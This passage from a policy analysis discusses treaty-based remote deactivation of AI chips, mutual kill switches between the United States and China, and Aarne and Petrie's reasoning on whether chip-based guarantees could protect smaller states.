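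With mutual switches, each power could disable the other's chips, so each would hesitate to break the agreement. This would work only if each could still respond after losing its own clusters, so the controls could not depend on those clusters. Even then, a false alarm or a stolen code could destroy computing power that both countries' economies relied on.

Other members would gain little direct protection. The treaty text allows remote deactivation of chips but gives that power to the Executive Council. Because the council needs consensus, the United States or China could veto its use against themselves, but a smaller state could not. A state that left the treaty would also have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable.

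Aarne and Petrie find a similar divide in what a leading state could promise through controls built into its chips. A promise not to develop technology that undermines nuclear deterrents would protect nuclear-armed states and the allies they defend. They also consider a broader guarantee that would cover states without nuclear weapons.

A kill switch or bond protects a recipient only if the recipient, or somebody willing to act for it, can use that mechanism against the provider. A small country might host chips worth only 1 to a provider that could gain 3 by cutting the country off. If 20 such countries agreed to act together, the provider would risk losing 20. Each would have to be willing to seize or disable the provider's chips on behalf of a single member, even though it might lose its own access as a result. The provider could weaken the group by offering some members better terms.
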